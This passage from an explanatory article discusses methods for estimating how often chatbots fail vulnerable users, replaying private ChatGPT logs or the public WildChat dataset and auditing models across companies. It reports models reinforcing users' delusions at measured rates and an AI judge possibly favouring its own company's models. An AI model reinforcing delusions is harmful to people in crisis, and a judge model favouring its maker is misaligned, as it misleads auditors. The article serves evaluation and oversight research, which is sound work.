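Williams and colleagues suggest choosing more of the conversations where failures are likely, then correcting the final estimate for this choice. Suppose a model fails on one in every 1,000 messages that show signs of psychosis or mania, which is one in ten million of all messages. If OpenAI replayed 200,000 messages with such signs, less than half a day's supply at current volume, it would see about 200 failures. This would be a large improvement without requiring more replies. The method would work only for users whose distress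 the software detects, so it could miss a delusion that looks like a physics question.

The simulation also replaces only one reply in each conversation. Like *DelusionEval*, it can show how a new model behaves late in someone's delusion, but not whether the delusion would have developed with that model. The researchers found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, but those estimates were for ordinary traffic, which contains very few conversations like the long delusional ones in the Stanford logs.

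The researchers used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, and conversations with file attachments. Someone who believes an intelligence agency is watching him may be especially likely to refuse data sharing or use a temporary chat, so the sample could underrepresent people with paranoid delusions. The study also included only Thinking models, which left out the Instant models whose self-harm scores fell in 2026.

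New uses make any forecast from past conversations less reliable. The researchers found that rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than they did between one model and the next, though changes to ChatGPT's system prompt during those weeks may explain some of this. They now think using the most recent conversations would have been better. But a new product has none, so OpenAI could not have replayed anyone's months of conversations with an always-on agent before launching one.

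### What outside auditors could do

Outsiders who cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations can use WildChat, a public dataset. Its creators gave people free access to chatbots based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, in return for permission to publish the conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of bad behaviour with those in private traffic.

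The public data worked well for its age. In the main study, which covered three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Auditors usually cannot see a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader increased the average error only modestly. Forecasts were much worse for faults involving tools and long tasks, which are nearly absent from WildChat.

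An auditor could use this method to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. The ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses invented conversations. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may have favoured other OpenAI models, but an auditor could use several judges from different companies.

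Auditors would learn little about psychosis from such a comparison. At the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4, about one reply in 20,000 would reinforce a delusion, so a sample of 10,000 might well contain none. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and people in crisis are unlikely to volunteer their conversations for publication. For these users, auditors would do better to replay logs from people who came to harm, as the Stanford researchers did for *DelusionEval*. They could then estimate how often a new model fails in such conversations, but they would need the company's data to know how many people have them.
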